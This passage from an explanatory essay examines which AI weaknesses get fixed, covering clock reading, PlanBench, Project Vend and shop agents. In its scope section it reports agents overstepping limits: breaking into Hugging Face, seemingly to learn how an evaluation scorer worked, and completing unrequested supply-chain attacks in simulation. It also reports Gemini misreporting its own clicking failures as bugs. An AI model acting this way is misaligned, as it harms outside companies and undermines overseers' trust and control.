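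Progress differed greatly between companies. The earlier Claude score comes from an older version of the ClockBench leaderboard, titled *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and the other scores are in the Stanford report.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 15.0% | GPT-5.4: 50.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 18.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 32.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 8.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 8.9% |

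Anthropic's improvement amounts to one more clock read correctly out of 180, although Opus 4.6 was a much stronger model than Opus 4.1 in most other respects. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. Alibaba's ordinary Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. General progress alone therefore can't explain OpenAI's sudden gain. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 on clocks or improved the way the model handles images.

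Anthropic's models seem to have narrowed the gap in clock reading within months. Güzelant and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as the automatic clock readers for their experiment because of their ClockBench results.

Few people would pay for a model that reads clocks, but a factory might pay for one that reads gauges. The two skills are closely related, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested both. In one example, GPT-5 read an ammeter as 26 amperes when it showed 20. When reading clocks, models answered "10:10" far too often, just as image generators draw it too often. GPT-5 gave that answer for more than 20% of the photographs of real clocks, and an older Qwen model did so for 73%. The researchers had included few clocks that showed 10:10. Watch advertisements usually show that time, so a test full of them would have given the models higher scores for the same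 habit.

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (synthsentience, 2026), a blog post written with the help of an AI model, describes informal experiments that suggest why reading clocks is hard for AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 was shown a pointer on a half-circle of letters and asked which letter it pointed at. It was right in all 185 trials when the pointer reached the letters. When the pointer covered only half the distance, it was right 53% of the time, and some of its answers were at the opposite end of the scale. The hour hand of a real clock also usually stops short of the numbers.

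Colouring the two hands differently almost eliminated confusion between them, but the models still read 11:40 as 12:40 because the hour hand was close to the 12. Adding a sentence to the prompt that explained the rule fixed this error but made both models read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Overall accuracy went from 76% to 80% for Opus and from 86% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from ten clock times repeated five times each, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

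There is much less evidence of how models' ability to count line crossings has changed. Toner gave the example in October 2025 but noted that the models in it were already a year old. In November 2026, Güzelant and colleagues still described such models as unreliable at precise geometry, but they cited a 2024 study. These sources don't show whether current models can count the crossings.

### Telling a repaired ability from familiar questions

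A high score on a once-difficult benchmark can mean that a model has acquired the ability or that its training included very similar tasks. Fresh variants, like the altered river-crossing riddle described earlier, can help to separate the two:

1. Write new versions of the questions that change something irrelevant to the skill, such as names, colours or the style of a drawing.
2. Give both versions to people, or to a conventional program that is known to have the skill, to check that the new ones are not simply harder.
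3. Compare how far the model's score falls with how far theirs does.

If a model has the general skill, its score should fall no further than the people's or the program's. A larger fall suggests that it relied on familiar details. For the strawberry question, a tester could ask about the misspelling "strawbery", which has two r's. A model that still answers "three" is recalling an answer instead of counting.

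PlanBench is a collection of planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Researchers gave GPT-5 and two other models 360 of its problems, first in their normal form and then with the descriptions scrambled to disguise their structure. They also tested LAMA, a conventional planning program. The totals below are sums of Stanford HAI's results for each of eight kinds of problem.

| System | Solved, normal form | Solved, scrambled |
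|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |

On the normal problems, GPT-5 appears to plan as well as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Scrambling the descriptions doesn't affect LAMA's results, which shows that the problems are logically just as hard, but GPT-5 solves a quarter fewer of them and DeepSeek R1 two-fifths fewer. Memorisation doesn't explain all of that drop, because people would probably also find it harder to reason about blocks if the text never called them blocks. GPT-5 has some planning ability that doesn't depend on familiar wording, but less than its score on the normal problems suggests.

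In a similar example, researchers in a 2025 study deliberately trained models to read clocks, using 5,000 artificial images. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not at reading photographs of clocks or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A benchmark containing only the familiar styles would have made the weakness look fixed. One of the researchers, Conde, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that models need training and testing on varied inputs.

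Newer models may have a milder form of the same problem. When GPT-5.6 read the clocks that the repaired image generator had drawn, it judged 72% of them correct when the requested time was a quarter-hour, such as 7:15, but only 51% when it was a time such as 7:17. Claude Opus 5's figures were 63% and 47%. A specialised clock-reading program found the generator equally accurate in both cases, at 78%, so the drop probably comes from errors in the two models' reading, perhaps because they round to the nearest five minutes. ClockBench keeps its full test set private, so developers can't train on the exact clocks, but they can still train on similar ones.

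Some repairs also work on cases outside the training data. Güzelant and colleagues trained a second copy of their image generator to draw a requested fraction of a round object, such as two-fifths of a pizza. It came within ten percentage points of the right fraction 89.5% of the time for objects in its training data and 88.8% of the time for other objects, so it had learned something about fractions of a circle that wasn't specific to the objects it trained on. Ordinary generators came that close about 20% of the time.

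### Running a small shop

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude manage a small shop in its office, a fridge with a payment terminal, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and discussed orders with employees. Toner is impressed that this worked at all, but lists several odd failures:

- When someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would consider the offer.
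- It sometimes invented the address of the account to which customers should send payments.
- After employees asked for cubes of tungsten, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money on them.
- It told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Software around the model could prevent the second and third of these. A fixed payment address and a rule against selling below cost are easy to program, and a shop owner who has them doesn't need the model to get these things right unaided. It is harder to write a rule for recognising a very good offer, or for resisting customers who enjoy talking the shopkeeper into silly purchases.

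Another experiment had several models compete to sell merchandise online. Gemini came last and wrote a blog post blaming a series of technical bugs. The organisers added a note explaining that all but one of the bugs were Gemini failing to click in the right place. Developers have since made progress on this weakness. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, the benchmark of computer tasks, rose during 2025 from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human level. Office agents are in demand, so this is a good example of developers fixing a weakness because customers want it fixed.

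A model that can click through a website can still be bad at running a shop. In late 2025, One Useful Thing still listed running a vending machine as something AI did badly. Profit is easy to measure, but it takes weeks to learn whether a shop is doing well, and the result depends on which customers come in. Models therefore get far less practice at running shops than at programming. Simulated shops would speed this up if the simulated customers were as inventive as real ones, such as Anthropic's staff.

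### Keeping within authorised scope

AI agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope by using systems or methods that their user has not permitted. This weakness became prominent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. That resembles reward hacking, but it also damaged an outside company.

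The UK's AI Security Institute later measured the problem in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so the harm can spread widely.

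This is the only case in the table in which a later model clearly did worse. The comparison mixes willingness with skill, however, because a run counted only if the model completed the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted it in more than 6.3% of runs but sometimes lacked the skill to finish. The institute also ran the test with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, so the rate doesn't apply to the product that customers use. Greater skill is still a concern, because a model that is just as willing to leave its scope becomes more dangerous as its hacking improves.

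In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Postponing a flagship product is expensive, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix this weakness and presumably would have done so if it had known a quick way.

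A developer can test whether an agent attacked a particular target. Rewarding good judgement about scope in general is much harder, because no instruction lists everything an agent must not do. An agent that breaks a rule may also finish its task more often, in which case training that scores only the finished task would favour that agent.

### Which views the cases fit

| Weakness | Who had reason to fix it | How it improved | Close variants | View it fits best |
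|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Developers facing ridicule | Unknown | No result found | Commercial repair or general progress |
| Generated hands | Sellers of image generators | Unknown | Clock hands still wrong | Commercial repair |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Developers competing on scores | Unknown | ARC-AGI-3 began near zero | General progress, perhaps with targeted data |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Developers competing on scores | Newer models and a better harness | No result found | General progress and workaround |
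| Reading clocks | Few customers, except for gauges | Probably some targeted work | Odd times and gauges cause errors | Targeted repair, but narrow |
| Line crossings | Few customers | Unknown | No result found | None |
| Running a shop | Sellers of business agents | Better control of software; the rest unknown | Online shop also struggled | Commercial repair in part, workaround in part |
| Authorised scope | Developers, customers, governments | Not fixed by September 2026 | New model did worse | Lasting where success is hard to check |

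Two of these cases don't fit well with the view that financial incentives determine which weaknesses get fixed. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose enormously although the skill had no customers, and the problem of scope remained although it kept OpenAI from launching a product. The first case fits better if good scores help to sell models. The second suggests that a strong incentive isn't enough when nobody knows how to train the right behaviour, although a few months is too short to call a weakness permanent.

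Between 2025 and early 2026, Claude models improved at nearly everything except reading clocks, which is hard to explain if general progress fixes specific weaknesses. Someone who expects broad transfer could reply that the gap closed soon afterwards, but outsiders can't tell whether general progress closed it without knowing whether Anthropic added clock images to its training data.

### Why famous weaknesses are a biased sample

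Developers are most likely to fix well-known weaknesses, so looking only at those makes fixes seem more common than they are. Suppose models have 1,000 weaknesses, 50 of them well known, and developers fix 80% of those 50 and 20% of the rest. Someone who follows only the well-known ones will conclude that 80% get fixed, but the overall figure is 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. The real rate is unknown because nobody has a full list of weaknesses.

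Failures that are easy to judge are also more likely to become well known. Anyone can see what is wrong with a picture of a six-fingered hand, so it spreads as a joke more readily than a subtly bad business plan. As a result, most of the cases in the table are weaknesses for which a developer could easily check whether a fix had worked. They offer little evidence against the view that weaknesses last where checking is hard, because the table includes few weaknesses of that kind.

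The starting scores are biased too, because people often build a test from questions that current models get wrong. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 20% of 1,000 easy questions. On a test made of the 200 questions the first model failed, it would score zero, while the second would get about 160 right, or 80%. That would look like great progress. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, and it can't account for a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-2. It matters more for small collections of trick questions.

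Articles and talks about jaggedness overrepresent weaknesses that haven't been fixed, because their writers look for failures that models still make. Once models could count the r's in "strawberry", that example stopped being useful, and by 2026 people were asking the car wash question instead.
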